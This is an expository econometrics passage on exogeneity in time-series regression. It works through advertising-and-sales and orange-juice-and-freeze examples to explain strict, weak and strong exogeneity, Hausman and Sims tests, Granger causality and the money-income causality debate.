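Common practice is to keep ordinary least squares and replace its standard errors with "HAC" ones, which allow for autocorrelation. This corrects the margin of error but leaves the estimate at 5/6. Ordinary least squares also forecasts less accurately, as *On Robust Inference in Time Series Regression* (2022) points out, because it ignores what last week's error implies about this week's. In the example, its mean squared error is 1.29, compared with 1 for the model with persistence.

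### Freezes that traders foresee

Weather looks like the safest exogenous variable, since no market can affect it. In *Orange Juice and Weather*, Roll (1984) studied frozen orange juice prices because more than 98 percent of American production came from the area around Orlando, Florida. He called the weather a "truly exogenous determinant of value". Stock and Watson's textbook example uses 612 months of data, from 1950 to 2000. The target y is the monthly percentage change in the price of orange juice concentrate, and the outside series x is the number of freezing degree days in Orlando, the sum of how far each day's minimum temperature fell below freezing, in degrees Fahrenheit. One more freezing degree day goes with a price rise of about half a percent in the same month, and the price keeps rising slightly for several months.

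The error can be correlated with next month's freezes because traders can predict the weather. If they expect a cold December, they buy in November, and November's price rises by more than November's weather explains. The error is then positive in months that precede a freeze. Roll found that price movements during the trading day even predicted the errors in the official temperature forecast for the following night. So freezes can be predetermined without being strictly exogenous, even though prices don't affect the weather.

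A small model gives the consequences for estimation. Let

x(t) = f(t−1) + e(t), n(t) = f(t) + w(t),

where f(t−1) is the part of this month's cold that traders foresaw last month and e(t) is the surprise. Both have variance 1. The error n(t) contains the traders' response to next month's expected cold, and w(t) stands for everything else that moves the price. Let w have variance 2 and a correlation of 0.75 from one month to the next, so that n has an autocorrelation of 0.5. Then

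Cov(x(t), n(t)) = 0 and Cov(x(t), n(t−1)) = Var(f) = 1.

Ordinary least squares uses only the first covariance and converges to β. Quasi-differencing brings in the second. With r for the autocorrelation of n, the covariance between the transformed x and the transformed error is

Cov(x(t) − r·x(t−1), n(t) − r·n(t−1)) = −r.

The transformed x has variance 2(1 + r²) = 2.5, so for β = 1 the estimate converges to 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. The estimate is too low because the price rises the month before a foreseen freeze, and quasi-differencing subtracts half of that rise from the price in the month of the freeze.

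Sims and Hayashi (1983), in *Nearly Efficient Estimation of Time Series Models*, found a way to remove autocorrelation from the errors without this damage. The idea is to subtract a fraction of the next period instead of the previous one. Since x(t) is uncorrelated with both n(t) and n(t+1), the ratio

Cov(x(t), y(t) − r·y(t+1)) / Cov(x(t), x(t) − r·x(t+1))

equals β. The table shows what each method converges to in the two systems. The true effect is 1 in both.

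| Method | Advertising that reacts to last week's sales | Freezes that traders foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.83 | 1 |
| Subtracting half of the previous period | 1 | 0.8 |
| Regression on y(t−1), x(t) and x(t−1) | 1 | 0.7 |
| Subtracting half of the next period, as above | 0.90 | 1 |

The methods differ in whether x must be unrelated to the whole error, n, or to its new part, u. The shop's advertising is correlated with n but not u, and the freezes are correlated with u but not n. Some of the disagreement in the literature comes from this difference. In 1980 Hansen and Hodrick asserted that GLS is inconsistent when regressors are predetermined. *Uncovering Bias in Uncovered Interest Parity Tests* (2024) contradicts this for invertible error processes, in which an analyst could recover each period's new shock from current and past errors. The 2024 paper is right about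 regressors like the shop's advertising, but GLS still fails in the freeze model, where the error process is invertible, because x is correlated with the new shock. Baillie and Kim (2018), in *Choices between OLS with robust inference and feasible GLS*, likewise found that ordinary least squares can have a larger or smaller bias than GLS, depending on which form of exogeneity fails.

Stock and Watson omit GLS from their slides, saying that strict exogeneity is "rarely plausible" in practice. That is a good reason for orange juice, but when a manager or central bank reacts to persistent shocks, ordinary least squares is unreliable too. The analyst has to decide which case applies to the series.

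### Testing exogeneity with an instrument

Hausman (1978), in *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, proposed a general test based on the idea that if two methods that should agree give different answers, one of their assumptions is wrong. Econometricians call the version that tests exogeneity the Wu–Hausman test. It compares ordinary least squares, which is more precise if x is exogenous, with a method that remains consistent even if x is not. To judge the gap between the two estimates, we need its variance. Hausman showed that if x is exogenous, this variance in large samples is the variance of the less precise estimate minus that of the more precise one.

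The second method needs an instrument, a variable that moves x but is unrelated to the error. Koopmans's rainfall is an instrument for price in the demand equation. In the shop where the manager responds to hidden demand, y = x + 2z + u and x = z + v. Suppose v is the local newspaper's weekly discount on advertising space, which the shop recorded, rather than the manager's whim. The instrumental-variable estimate divides the covariance of the discount with sales by its covariance with advertising. This gives 1/1 = 1, the true effect, while ordinary least squares gives 2. With two years of weekly data, the standard error of the gap is about 0.12, so a gap of 1 leaves little doubt that advertising is endogenous. An equivalent test regresses advertising on the discount and adds the residual to the sales regression. The residual here is z, and its coefficient is 2, whereas it would be zero if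 advertising were exogenous.

Without an instrument, data on x and y can't show whether x is exogenous in this shop. The residuals are uncorrelated with x either way. A second shop could have a true advertising effect of 2, no hidden demand, and luck with variance 3. In both shops, advertising has variance 2, sales have variance 11, and their covariance is 4. Everything is normally distributed and independent from week to week, so the two shops produce data with the same distribution. Advertising is exogenous only in the second shop, but no test on the advertising and sales series can distinguish the two.

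The instrument supplies the missing information only because the analyst assumes that it is exogenous. Suppose the analyst uses the budget for window displays as the instrument. The same manager sets this budget by the same judgement, so it equals x plus noise. The instrumental-variable estimate is then 4/2 = 2, the same as the ordinary least squares estimate, so the test detects no problem.

A valid instrument can also be too weak. If the newspaper's discount accounts for only 1 percent of the variance of v, the standard error of the gap after two years is about 1.7, so a gap of 1 could easily arise by chance. Doko Tchatoka and Dufour (2016), in *Exogeneity tests, incomplete models, weak identification and non-Gaussian distributions*, proved that exogeneity tests have little power when instruments are weak. If the instruments carry no information about the effect, a test at the 5 percent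 level rejects exogeneity at most 5 percent of the time, even when exogeneity is false. Failing to reject is therefore weak evidence for exogeneity unless the instrument is strong.

Strict exogeneity is easier to test because it restricts how the error relates to future x. Estima's *Testing Specification* describes a test by Sims that checks whether the error is uncorrelated with later values of x. In the freeze model, next month's cold has a coefficient of 1/2 when added to the regression, but under strict exogeneity the coefficient would be 0. The shop with hidden demand passes this test, however, because nothing in that example carries over from one week to the next. The slides end with the advice to "think hard!" about whether x is exogenous at all, which is a more difficult question.

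### Which equation the error belongs to

The error of the best linear forecast is uncorrelated with x by construction, so x is always exogenous in the forecaster's equation. A forecaster can therefore object that these are not real conditions. In the shop with hidden demand, advertising is even strictly exogenous in the equation with the slope of 2, but it is not predetermined in the equation with the true effect.

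The objection is correct for a purely predictive regression, and it explains why the condition matters so little to forecasters. The condition becomes a claim about the world once the coefficient is defined independently of the regression, for example as the change in sales if the owner spends one more unit. Pearl notes that a "conditional model" of y given x can mean the distribution of y when x happens to take a value, the distribution of y when someone sets x to that value, or the structural equation that produces y. The error is guaranteed to be uncorrelated with x only under the first meaning.

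Even in a predictive regression, the error is guaranteed to be uncorrelated only with the regressors in the equation. If these include the whole past of both series, the forecast error is automatically uncorrelated with current and past x, but it may still be correlated with future x. Strict exogeneity therefore still imposes a restriction in forecasting, one close to Granger noncausality from y to x.

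Whether freezes are predetermined also depends on what the coefficient means. Suppose traders respond fully to news as soon as they have it, with a price rise of 1 for each unit of expected or actual cold. The price change is then e(t) + f(t) + w(t), where e(t) is this month's surprise, f(t) is next month's expected cold, and w(t) is everything else. A regression on x(t) gives a slope of 1/2, because the price had already risen in response to the foreseen half of the freeze. This slope correctly measures the price rise in the month of a freeze that arrives with the usual warning, and freezes are predetermined in that equation. The effect of a freeze that nobody foresaw is 1. For that coefficient the error is f(t) − f(t−1) + w(t), and its covariance with x(t) is −1, so freezes are not predetermined. The difference between the two coefficients is probably small in Stock and Watson's monthly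 data, because forecasts a month ahead are poor, but it could be large with daily prices, because forecasts for the coming night are good.

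## Weak exogeneity

In the freeze example, the answer changed with the coefficient because each coefficient comes with its own error term. Engle and colleagues (*Econometrica*, 1983) objected to definitions built on such errors, because the errors contain unknown parameters and their lack of correlation with x may be true by construction or may be a hypothesis that the data could refute. They instead defined exogeneity through the distribution of the observed series. A variable is weakly exogenous for a given purpose if an analyst can take its values as given, without modelling how they arise, and lose no relevant information from the sample.

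### Splitting the joint distribution

Given everything that happened up to last week, this week's sales and advertising have a joint probability density. The rules of probability always allow an analyst to split it in two:

D(y(t), x(t) | past) = D(y(t) | x(t), past; λ1) · D(x(t) | past; λ2)

The first factor is the conditional model, with parameters λ1, which gives the distribution of sales at each level of advertising. The second is the marginal model, with parameters λ2, which describes how the shop sets its advertising. The "past" includes earlier values of both series, so the marginal model can contain feedback from earlier sales.

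The parameters of interest are the quantities the analyst wants to know. Advertising is weakly exogenous for them if the analyst can compute them from λ1 alone, and if λ1 and λ2 are variation free, meaning that any permitted value of one can occur with any permitted value of the other.

To see why these requirements prevent a loss of information, take logarithms and add up the weeks. The log-likelihood, which measures how well given parameter values account for the data, becomes

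Σ log D(y(t) | x(t), past; λ1) + Σ log D(x(t) | past; λ2).

Changing λ1 affects only the first sum, because the second is the same for every value of λ1. Even a perfect model of the manager's budgeting would therefore not change the maximum-likelihood estimate of a slope in λ1 or its margin of error. If λ1 and λ2 were not variation free, modelling the budgeting could help, because an estimate of λ2 would rule out some values of λ1.

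### A slope in each direction

In the simplest case, two series are normally distributed and each week is independent of the others. Five parameters describe their joint distribution: two means, two variances and a covariance. Pollock shows how these map onto the parameters of the conditional and marginal models. The conditional model of y given x has an intercept, a slope and a residual variance, and the marginal model has the mean and variance of x.

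In the shop where the manager responds to hidden demand, advertising has variance 2, sales have variance 11 and their covariance is 4. The slope of sales on advertising is therefore 4/2 = 2, and the residual variance is 11 − 16/2 = 3. Any slope and any positive residual variance can be combined with any mean and variance of advertising to give a valid normal distribution, so advertising is weakly exogenous for the slope.

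The same argument applies when advertising is regressed on sales. The slope is 4/11 and the residual variance is 2 − 16/11 = 6/11. These can vary independently of the mean and variance of sales, so sales are weakly exogenous for this slope. Weak exogeneity therefore does not show which series influences the other.

This symmetry depends on the normal distribution. Suppose quiet weeks and campaign weeks are equally common, with advertising spread normally around −m in the former and m in the latter, with variance 1. Let y = x + u, where u also has variance 1. The distribution of sales given advertising doesn't involve m, so advertising is weakly exogenous for its parameters. In the other direction, a histogram of sales has humps at −m and m, and expected advertising given sales is

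E[x | y] = y/2 + (m/2) · tanh(my/2),

an S-shaped curve that also depends on m. The histogram therefore contains information about the curve, and an analyst who leaves sales unmodelled throws it away.

Zhang, Zhang and Schölkopf (2015), in *Distinguishing Cause from Effect Based on Exogeneity*, used this asymmetry to infer the direction of causation. They estimated the marginal and conditional distributions on many resampled copies of the data and tested whether the two sets of estimates varied independently. If the estimates are independent in only one direction, they take that direction as causal. The inference requires that the variables be causally related and have no common cause, so it would not be safe in the shop example with hidden demand. They describe weak exogeneity as a statistical concept, not a causal one.

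### The slope of 2 and the effect of 1

Advertising is weakly exogenous for the predictive slope of 2 but not for the true effect, β = 1. By the earlier formula,

β = slope − γα · Var(z)/Var(x).

The slope belongs to λ1, but γ, α and the variance of hidden demand do not, so the first requirement fails.

Modelling x as well, the usual remedy when weak exogeneity fails, would not help in this shop. The earlier pair of shops, one with an effect of 1 and hidden demand and the other with an effect of 2 and no hidden demand, had the same joint distribution of sales and advertising. They therefore have the same λ1 and λ2, so these parameters cannot determine β.

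The remedy does work once the analyst has an instrument. Let d be the newspaper's discount on advertising space, with x = πd + z and π = 1. Then z = x − πd, and substituting this into y = x + 2z + u gives

y = 3x − 2d + u.

This is the conditional model of sales given advertising and the discount. Its coefficients are β + γ on x and −γπ on d. Neither equals β, but combining them with π gives β = 3 + (−2)/π = 1. Since π is a parameter of the marginal model of advertising, advertising is still not weakly exogenous for β, and the analyst has to model it. Nymoen's lecture slides, *Exogeneity* (2014), interpret a significant Wu–Hausman test to mean that the marginal model contains information about β.

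### Feedback and the stability condition

Now remove hidden demand and let the manager react to last week's sales:

y(t) = ρy(t−1) + βx(t) + u(t)

x(t) = φy(t−1) + v(t)

The conditional model has the parameters ρ, β and the variance of u, and the marginal model has φ and the variance of v. If these parameters can take any values in any combination, with the variances positive, advertising is weakly exogenous for β. Advertising is not strictly exogenous, because it responds to past sales, but this feedback does not violate weak exogeneity because both models condition on past sales.

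The second requirement can still fail, because an analyst may want to rule out a shop whose sales explode. Putting the second equation into the first gives

y(t) = (ρ + βφ)y(t−1) + βv(t) + u(t),

which is stable only if |ρ + βφ| < 1. Take ρ = 0.5. If φ = −0.5, then β must lie between −1 and 3. If φ = 0.5, it must lie between −3 and 1. The permitted range of β now depends on φ, so λ1 and λ2 are no longer variation free. Pollock gives the same argument for his farm market, where growers respond to last season's price. If they respond with a coefficient of 0.8, stability limits the slope of price on quantity to between −1.25 and 1.25.

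White and Pettenuzzo (2010), in *Granger Causality, Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, consider this a serious limitation of policy analysis methods that rely on weak exogeneity. They propose a framework that doesn't require weak exogeneity, and accept that their estimates may be less precise. In their view, weak exogeneity mainly makes estimation efficient and isn't needed for consistency.

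For a single shop, ignoring the restriction loses very little information. With β = 1, φ = −0.5, noise terms of variance 1 and two years of weekly data, the standard error of the estimate of β is about 0.1. The limits of −1 and 3 are about twenty standard errors from the true value, so knowing them adds almost nothing. The restriction would matter in a short sample from a shop close to instability.

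Even without the stability condition, advertising in the feedback system is not weakly exogenous for the share of a lucky week's extra sales that carries over into the next week. That share is ρ + βφ. With ρ = 0.5, β = 1 and φ = −0.5, it is zero, because the manager cuts advertising by half a unit for every extra unit of sales, which cancels the half that would otherwise carry over. The share depends on φ, which belongs to the marginal model. Nymoen makes the same point about a system's eigenvalues, which govern its dynamics.

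So in the same shop, with the same data, advertising is weakly exogenous for its effect on sales but not for the persistence of luck. Whether advertising is exogenous depends on the quantity of interest. Forecasts several weeks ahead also involve the manager's reactions, so they require a further condition, strong exogeneity. Super exogeneity concerns whether β would stay the same if the budget rule changed, which weak exogeneity does not guarantee.

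### Weakly exogenous without being predetermined, and the reverse

When luck persists and the manager reacts to last week's sales, advertising is correlated with the whole error n, and ordinary least squares converged to 5/6 instead of 1. Advertising is nevertheless weakly exogenous for β in that shop. Its conditional model is

y(t) = ρy(t−1) + βx(t) − ρβx(t−1) + u(t),

and its marginal model is still x(t) = φy(t−1) + v(t). The two share no parameters. Least squares went wrong because it regressed sales on advertising alone and ignored the past. Weak exogeneity allows the analyst to skip the model of advertising, but the model of sales still has to be right.

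Freezes that traders foresee are the opposite case. They are predetermined, so ordinary least squares is consistent, but they are not weakly exogenous for β. To keep the algebra short, let the other influences on price, w, have variance 1 and no persistence. This month's error, n(t) = y(t) − βx(t), then has variance 2, and half of that comes from the cold that traders expect next month. The best forecast of next month's freezing is therefore half of this month's error:

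E[x(t+1) | past] = ½[y(t) − βx(t)].

The effect of freezes on prices, β, appears in the marginal model of the weather. An analyst could estimate β without a price equation by regressing each month's freezing on the previous month's price change and freezing, then dividing one coefficient by the other. In long samples, using both models gives an estimate with three quarters of the variance of least squares, so leaving the weather unmodelled loses as much precision as discarding every fourth month of data.

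Like *Linear Regression with Weak Exogeneity*, *Causality versus Serial Correlation* (2026) uses "weak exogeneity" for a condition on the errors. It defines the term as structural shocks having zero expectation given the past of the variables inside and outside the system, and proposes a test that separates violations of this condition from influence running the other way. Freezes are weakly exogenous in this sense but not in that of Engle, Hendry and Richard. Feedback can still bias estimates under this condition. In simulations with 200 quarters of American macroeconomic data, *Linear Regression with Weak Exogeneity* found that least squares with 50 regressors had a bias of about one standard deviation in the direction of the feedback.

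### Exogeneity by choice of parameters

If exogeneity depends on parameters, an analyst might seem able to create it by choosing them well. Pearl makes this objection with two variables that each take the values 0 and 1. Suppose the shop either advertises or does not, every week is either good or poor, and 100 weeks turn out like this:

| | Poor weeks | Good weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No advertising | 45 | 15 |
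| Advertising | 10 | 30 |

We can describe the distribution by the probabilities of the four cells: 0.45, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.30. The probability of advertising is then 0.10 + 0.30, and the probability of a good week given advertising is 0.30/(0.10 + 0.30). The marginal and conditional models share parameters, so advertising seems not to be exogenous. We can also describe the same distribution by three numbers: the probability of advertising, 0.4, and the probabilities of a good week with and without it, 0.75 and 0.25. The two models then share no parameters, so advertising seems to be exogenous. By the second method, every variable would be exogenous relative to any other. Pearl found it inconceivable that a concept so important for estimation and decisions could be so sensitive to notation.

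Pearl defines x as exogenous for a quantity if any two models with the same distribution of y given x also agree on that quantity. In the shop example, x is whether the shop advertises and y is whether it has a good week. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a good week with and without advertising, is (0.45 × 0.30)/(0.15 × 0.10) = 9. It would still be 9 if the shop advertised in 60 weeks out of 100 and the chances of a good week with and without advertising stayed the same, so an analyst can compute it without knowing how often the shop advertises. Pearl's other ratio, (0.45 × 0.15)/(0.30 × 0.10) = 2.25, would fall to 0.44, so computing it does require that knowledge.

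The objection about notation applies mainly to a textbook definition, quoted by Pearl, which says the parameters of one model must "not appear in" the other. Zhang and colleagues' version requires only that *some* parameterisation separate the two models. Using the four cell probabilities is then not a problem, because the three-number description separates them. Pearl's own criterion is also close to the first requirement of Engle, Hendry and Richard, that the parameters of interest depend only on λ1.

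In this table, advertising is still weakly exogenous for every feature of the distribution of good weeks given advertising. A defender of the definition can answer that estimation is also meaningless until someone names the parameter. In the shop example, 2 is an excellent estimate of the predictive slope but a bad estimate of the effect of advertising. An analyst who chooses the parameter to suit the method has changed the question, and doing the same would make any estimator look good.

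That reply is sound for estimation, but it doesn't answer Pearl's other criticism, that the definition fails to distinguish structural parameters, such as the effect of advertising, from statistical ones, such as a regression slope. In the example of the shop with hidden demand, the definition gave the right result for β only because the sales equation included z. An analyst who hadn't thought of demand would write y = βx + ε, treat ε as the error of the conditional model, and find advertising weakly exogenous for β. The analyst would estimate β as 2, with a small standard error, and checking the two requirements would not reveal the mistake.

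## Feedback from the target, Granger causality and strong exogeneity

Weak exogeneity concerns estimation. Even when it holds, a forecast several weeks ahead may need a model of how the shop sets its advertising, because the manager may adjust her budget in response to sales during those weeks. The analyst can check for this by testing whether past sales help to predict advertising. The economist Clive Granger formally defined this idea in 1969.

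### Granger noncausality

Sales do not Granger-cause advertising if

D(x(t) | past x, past y) = D(x(t) | past x).

Someone forecasting advertising from its own history then gains nothing by adding the sales history. Granger's own version compares linear forecasts instead of whole distributions, so it requires that past sales not improve the best linear forecast of advertising.

In the shop with feedback and no hidden demand, suppose half of last week's sales carry over (ρ = 0.5), each unit of advertising adds one unit of sales (β = 1), and the manager spends 0.4 times last week's sales plus a random amount (φ = 0.4). All noise terms have variance 1. Forecasting advertising from its own past gives a mean squared error of 1.20. Adding last week's sales lowers the error to 1, so sales Granger-cause advertising. If φ were 0, the error would be 1 with or without last week's sales.

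Advertising does not Granger-cause sales in this shop, even though each unit of it raises sales by one unit. Substituting the manager's rule into the sales equation gives

y(t) = 0.9y(t−1) + v(t) + u(t),

so past advertising adds nothing for a forecaster who knows last week's sales. Advertising works within the week here, and the definition covers only the contribution of past values. An analyst who took the word "cause" literally would conclude that sales drive advertising and that advertising does nothing.

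The result also depends on what else the forecaster knows. Suppose that advertising has no effect, and that demand raises advertising at once but raises sales a week later:

x(t) = z(t) + v(t), y(t) = z(t−1) + u(t).

Past advertising then reduces the error of the sales forecast from 2 to 1.5, so advertising Granger-causes sales. If the forecaster also has a record of demand, the error is 1 whether or not the forecast uses past advertising, so advertising no longer Granger-causes sales.

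Extra information can also create Granger causality. Suppose that advertising works after a week and that the shop advertises more when a rival does. With k for the rival's advertising, also of variance 1, let

x(t) = k(t) + v(t), y(t) = x(t−1) − 2k(t−1) + u(t).

Without data on the rival, past advertising does not help predict sales, because the covariance between them is 2 − 2 = 0. In a regression that includes k, past advertising has a coefficient of 1.

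Granger's definition referred to all the information in the universe, which removes the choice of what to include but makes the definition impossible to apply. *Granger Causality* (Hendry, 2017) explains that, in practice, researchers test whether adding past values of one series improves a model of a few others. Hendry argues that such a test cannot reveal causality or its absence. The predictive links may also hold only for a time. Under the gold standard, for instance, movements of money determined interest rates in the participating countries, whereas with floating exchange rates interest rates can affect flows of currency. If the average levels of two unrelated series shift together, past values of one may seem to help predict the other in a model that assumes constant averages.

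Granger's definition looks one period ahead, which can matter when other variables are in the data. Suppose the manager follows an accountant's recommendation, w, from the week before, and the accountant bases it on sales in the week before that:

x(t) = w(t−1) + v(t), w(t) = 0.4y(t−1) + e(t).

Once a forecaster knows w, past sales do not improve the forecast of next week's advertising, but they do improve the forecast for the week after, because the accountant will have reacted to them by then. Dufour and Renault (1998), in *Short Run and Long Run Causality in Time Series*, defined causality separately for each horizon and showed that when the forecast also uses variables like w, noncausality one step ahead does not imply noncausality at longer horizons.

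### Forecasting sales along a given advertising path

Suppose sales this week are 10 and the manager keeps to her usual rule, with φ = 0.4. Next week she will spend 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, so expected sales are 0.5 × 10 + 4 = 9. Repeating this step forecasts both series jointly. An analyst who has only the sales equation must supply the future advertising values, and might hold them at the normal level of 0.

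| Weeks ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected advertising under the manager's rule | 4 | 3.6 | 3.24 |
| Expected sales under the manager's rule | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| Expected sales with advertising held at 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The last row is right if the owner takes over and holds advertising at 0. If the manager stays in charge, it is 6 units too low by the third week. Forecasting software may not warn about this error. Stata, a statistics package, checks before solving a model that every exogenous variable has values for the whole forecast period, but a column of zeros passes that check.

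The analyst could instead supply the expected values 4, 3.6 and 3.24. That gives the right average forecast, but the interval around it is too narrow, as it was with the temperature forecasts. Two weeks ahead, the error variance appears to be 1.25 when it is really 3.62.

Suppose advertising is 4 next week and 6 the week after. Expected sales in the second week depend on how these numbers came about.

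If the owner sets them by hand, the sales equation gives expected sales of 0.5 × 10 + 4 = 9 next week and 0.5 × 9 + 6 = 10.5 the week after.

If the manager chose them by her usual rule, the 6 is evidence about sales in the week before. Let week 0 be the current week. Sales in week 1 are 9 + u(1), so advertising in week 2 is

x(2) = 0.4 × [9 + u(1)] + v(2) = 3.6 + 0.4u(1) + v(2).

The observed 6 is 2.4 above the expected 3.6. Part of the surprise comes from luck in week 1 and part from the manager's whim. Since both have variance 1, the best estimate of the luck is

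E[u(1) | x(2) = 6] = 0.4/(0.4² + 1) × 2.4 = 0.83.

Expected sales in week 1 are therefore 9.83, not 9, and expected sales in week 2 are 0.5 × 9.83 + 6 = 10.91. The difference of 0.41 between the conditional and the interventional forecast is

ρ · φ/(φ² + 1) · [x(2) − φ · 9].

The difference between the two forecasts is zero if φ = 0. Advertising in week 2 is then set arbitrarily, so its value of 6 gives no information about week 1, and both forecasts are 10.5.

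The factorisation behind weak exogeneity shows why this holds in general. Multiplying the weekly densities together gives

∏ D(y(t) | x(t), past) · ∏ D(x(t) | past).

The joint density of sales y and advertising x can be written as two products over time. The first multiplies the densities of each period's sales given current advertising and the past of both series, and the second multiplies the densities of each period's advertising given the same past. If the second product does not contain past sales, it is the density of the whole advertising path, so the first is the density of sales given that path. With feedback, the second product does contain past sales, and the first is no longer the density of sales given the path the manager chose. Engle, Hendry and Richard therefore defined x as strongly exogenous if it is weakly exogenous and y does not Granger-cause it. When x is strongly exogenous,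 an analyst can treat its future path as given when forecasting y.

Strong exogeneity is enough for forecasting from a path that someone observes, but not from one that someone sets. In the shop with hidden demand and no feedback, advertising is strongly exogenous for the predictive slope of 2, but that slope is wrong for a path that the owner sets. Without feedback, the forecasts for observed and set paths are the same only if nothing else links advertising to the causes of sales, as in the example with 10.5.

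Hendry also applies the requirement to policy: an analysis more than one period ahead, conditional on a path for the policy instrument, requires that the target does not Granger-cause the instrument. That seems too strong when the policymaker can hold to the path. Past feedback does not invalidate the forecast of 10.5, because the owner's decision replaces the manager's rule. The forecast instead requires the sales equation to stay the same after the change. Hendry's warning does apply to a policymaker who announces a path but will react to events again next month, because the actual path will then differ from the announced one.

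Feedback can also mislead analysts who compare models on past data. In a dynamic simulation, they run a model forward from the start of the sample, using the recorded values of x but not those of y. Suppose advertising has no effect on sales, sales have ρ = 0.9, and the manager sets advertising equal to last week's sales plus a random amount, so φ = 1. In the simulation, the true model soon settles at the average and explains almost none of the variation in sales. A model that wrongly attributes sales to this week's advertising explains 68 percent, because the advertising series contains last week's sales. Hendry warns against selecting models by how well they track the data in such simulations.

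### Sims's test

If sales affect later advertising, later advertising contains information about earlier sales. In the path example, observing advertising of 6 instead of 3.6 raised the estimate of the previous week's sales from 9 to 9.83. The economist Christopher Sims turned this into a test in 1972. The analyst regresses y on past, present and future values of x, and tests whether the coefficients on the future values are all zero. In the shop with φ = 0.4, regressing sales on past, present and next week's advertising gives a coefficient of 0.42 on next week's. With φ = 0, that coefficient is zero.

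Sims proved that, for linear forecasts, when y is regressed on past, current and future x, the coefficients on future x are zero if and only if y does not Granger-cause x. This is why the same test served earlier as a check on strict exogeneity. The error of the best regression of y on current and past x is uncorrelated with future x only if y contains nothing that helps predict x beyond x's own past. According to Estima's *Testing Causality*, "exogeneity test" has come to mean a test for the absence of Granger causality.

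The equivalence between Granger's and Sims's conditions fails when forecasts need not be linear. Chamberlain (1981), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, replaced linear prediction with statistical independence. Granger's condition is then that next period's x is independent of past y, given past x, and Sims's is that y is independent of future x, given current and past x. Granger's condition still implies Sims's, but not the other way round. In Chamberlain's counterexample, a fair coin toss sets y to 1 or −1 in each of two periods, and x in the third period is the product of the two values. Each value of y on its own is independent of x, so Sims's condition holds, but the two together determine x, so Granger's condition fails.

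Chamberlain restored the equivalence by making Sims's condition control for past y as well as past x. The modified condition is equivalent to Granger noncausality, provided that the influence of the distant past fades. Tests of the two conditions can still give different results. If the true relation is curved and the analyst fits a line, past y may help correct the line's error, so that a test finds Granger causality where there is none. If the data begin after the process did, the missing early values can also bias the two tests differently.

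Future values of x can help predict y even without feedback from y to x. Chamberlain's application uses data on many people over several years, where y might be whether a married woman has a job and x whether she gave birth that year. If a lasting, unmeasured characteristic affects both, later births are related to it too, so they help predict whether she works now.

### Money and income

Sims devised the test to settle an argument about monetary policy. Monetarists held that changes in the money supply drive changes in national income. Their opponents could reply that banks create more money when business is good, so income drives money. Both accounts imply that money and income are correlated, and until then economists had mostly relied on theory to decide which caused the other.

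In *Money, Income, and Causality* (1972), Sims used American data from after the Second World War to regress income on past, present and future money, and money on past, present and future income. Future money did not matter in the first regression, but future income did in the second. By his theorem, this meant that income did not Granger-cause money, but money Granger-caused income. He concluded that the data agreed with causation running one way, from money to income, and that economists could treat money as exogenous when regressing income on it. Mises Wire's *Granger Causality* quotes him as acknowledging that the method rests on "a sophisticated version of the post hoc ergo propter hoc principle", the inference that what comes after an event comes because of it.

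The 1972 study had only two variables. In 1980 Sims added interest rates and, as Leamer reports, found the opposite. One possible explanation is that interest rates act like demand in the example where demand reaches sales a week late. If a fall in interest rates raises money quickly and income slowly, money will predict income until the interest rate is included in the data.

Leamer objected that nothing in the method determined which variables belonged in the list. Sims had first used money and income alone, then wages, unemployment and prices at home and abroad, and later interest rates, domestic prices and the federal budget. Benjamin Friedman had included credit.

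Later studies reached conflicting results. Stock and Watson (1987), in *Interpreting the Evidence on Money-Income Causality*, traced some of the disagreement to how researchers had handled trends. When they modeled the trends explicitly, unexpected changes in M1, a narrow measure of money, helped to predict industrial production even with a price index and an interest rate in the model. In 1993 Friedman and Kenneth Kuttner reran this specification on data extended to 1990, and money no longer helped. It also stopped helping in the original period when they replaced the Treasury bill rate with the rate on commercial paper, which is short-term company debt. A result that depends on the choice between two short-term interest rates is weak evidence about what would happen if a central bank changed the money supply.

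*Money-Income Causality*, a critical review of this literature, reports that the radical conclusion from such regressions, that money has no effect on the real economy, "made few converts". It recommends a broad study of institutions and historical episodes, with regressions in a supporting role. That advice is sound for Sims's question, because an episode in which the authorities changed the money supply for reasons unrelated to business conditions is close to setting x by hand, unlike a forecasting regression on data from ordinary times.

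### Where prediction and causation differ

Shops sell many Christmas cards in November. With monthly data, a forecaster who looked back only three months would find that card sales help to predict Christmas. Looking back twelve months predicts Christmas perfectly, so card sales then add nothing. Under the full definition, which includes enough of Christmas's own past, card sales do not Granger-cause Christmas.

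Weather forecasts can Granger-cause the weather, because the weather's own past predicts it poorly and forecasts improve the prediction. Leamer notes that forecasts regularly precede the weather, and proposes "precedence" as a more accurate name for what the test measures. The Granger causality would disappear if the analyst included all the data the meteorologist used, but choosing those data requires already knowing how forecasts are made. By Leamer's own criterion, forecasts do not cause the weather, because the weather would stay the same if the forecast changed for an unrelated reason, for example if someone forced the meteorologist at gunpoint to predict sunshine.

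Prices often reflect traders' forecasts. In the earlier model of freezes that traders foresee, the best forecast of next month's freezing used this month's price, so the price of orange juice Granger-causes the weather in Florida. This also affects price forecasts that assume a future path for the weather. Suppose an analyst conditions on a freeze of 2 units next month. On average, traders will have foreseen half of it, and this month's price will be 1 unit higher than the weather so far would suggest. If nobody foresaw the freeze, it would leave this month's price unchanged. A scenario that specifies only the size of the freeze therefore does not determine this month's price.

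The opposite error occurs when a policy works too well. Suppose advertising works after a week, and the manager learns a week in advance how many sales a street closure, s, will cost:

y(t) = x(t−1) − s(t−1) + u(t).

She advertises just enough to make up the loss, x = s. Sales then vary only by chance, with a variance of 1 instead of the 2 it would be without her response. Past advertising does not help to predict sales, so it does not Granger-cause them, although it offset every loss. If her response were less exact, x = s + v, a regression of sales on advertising and closures would recover the true effects of 1 and −1.

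Buiter's *Granger Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness* describes the same result in a model of an economy with rational expectations. Under a variety of feedback rules, some of them optimal, the policy instrument did not Granger-cause its target, and in some cases the target Granger-caused the instrument. But the instrument was effective in every example.

Real data on advertising show a pattern like the shop's. In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) compared how well models of total advertising and total consumer spending forecast data outside the sample used to fit them. They could not reject the hypothesis that advertising does not cause consumption, and found some evidence that consumption may cause advertising. Firms that set their advertising budgets as a share of recent sales would produce this feedback. Buiter's mechanism is a less likely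 reason for the lack of clear evidence that advertising causes consumption, because it would require firms to advertise more whenever spending was about to fall. Advertising could instead work too quickly to show up in lagged values, or move spending between brands without changing the total.

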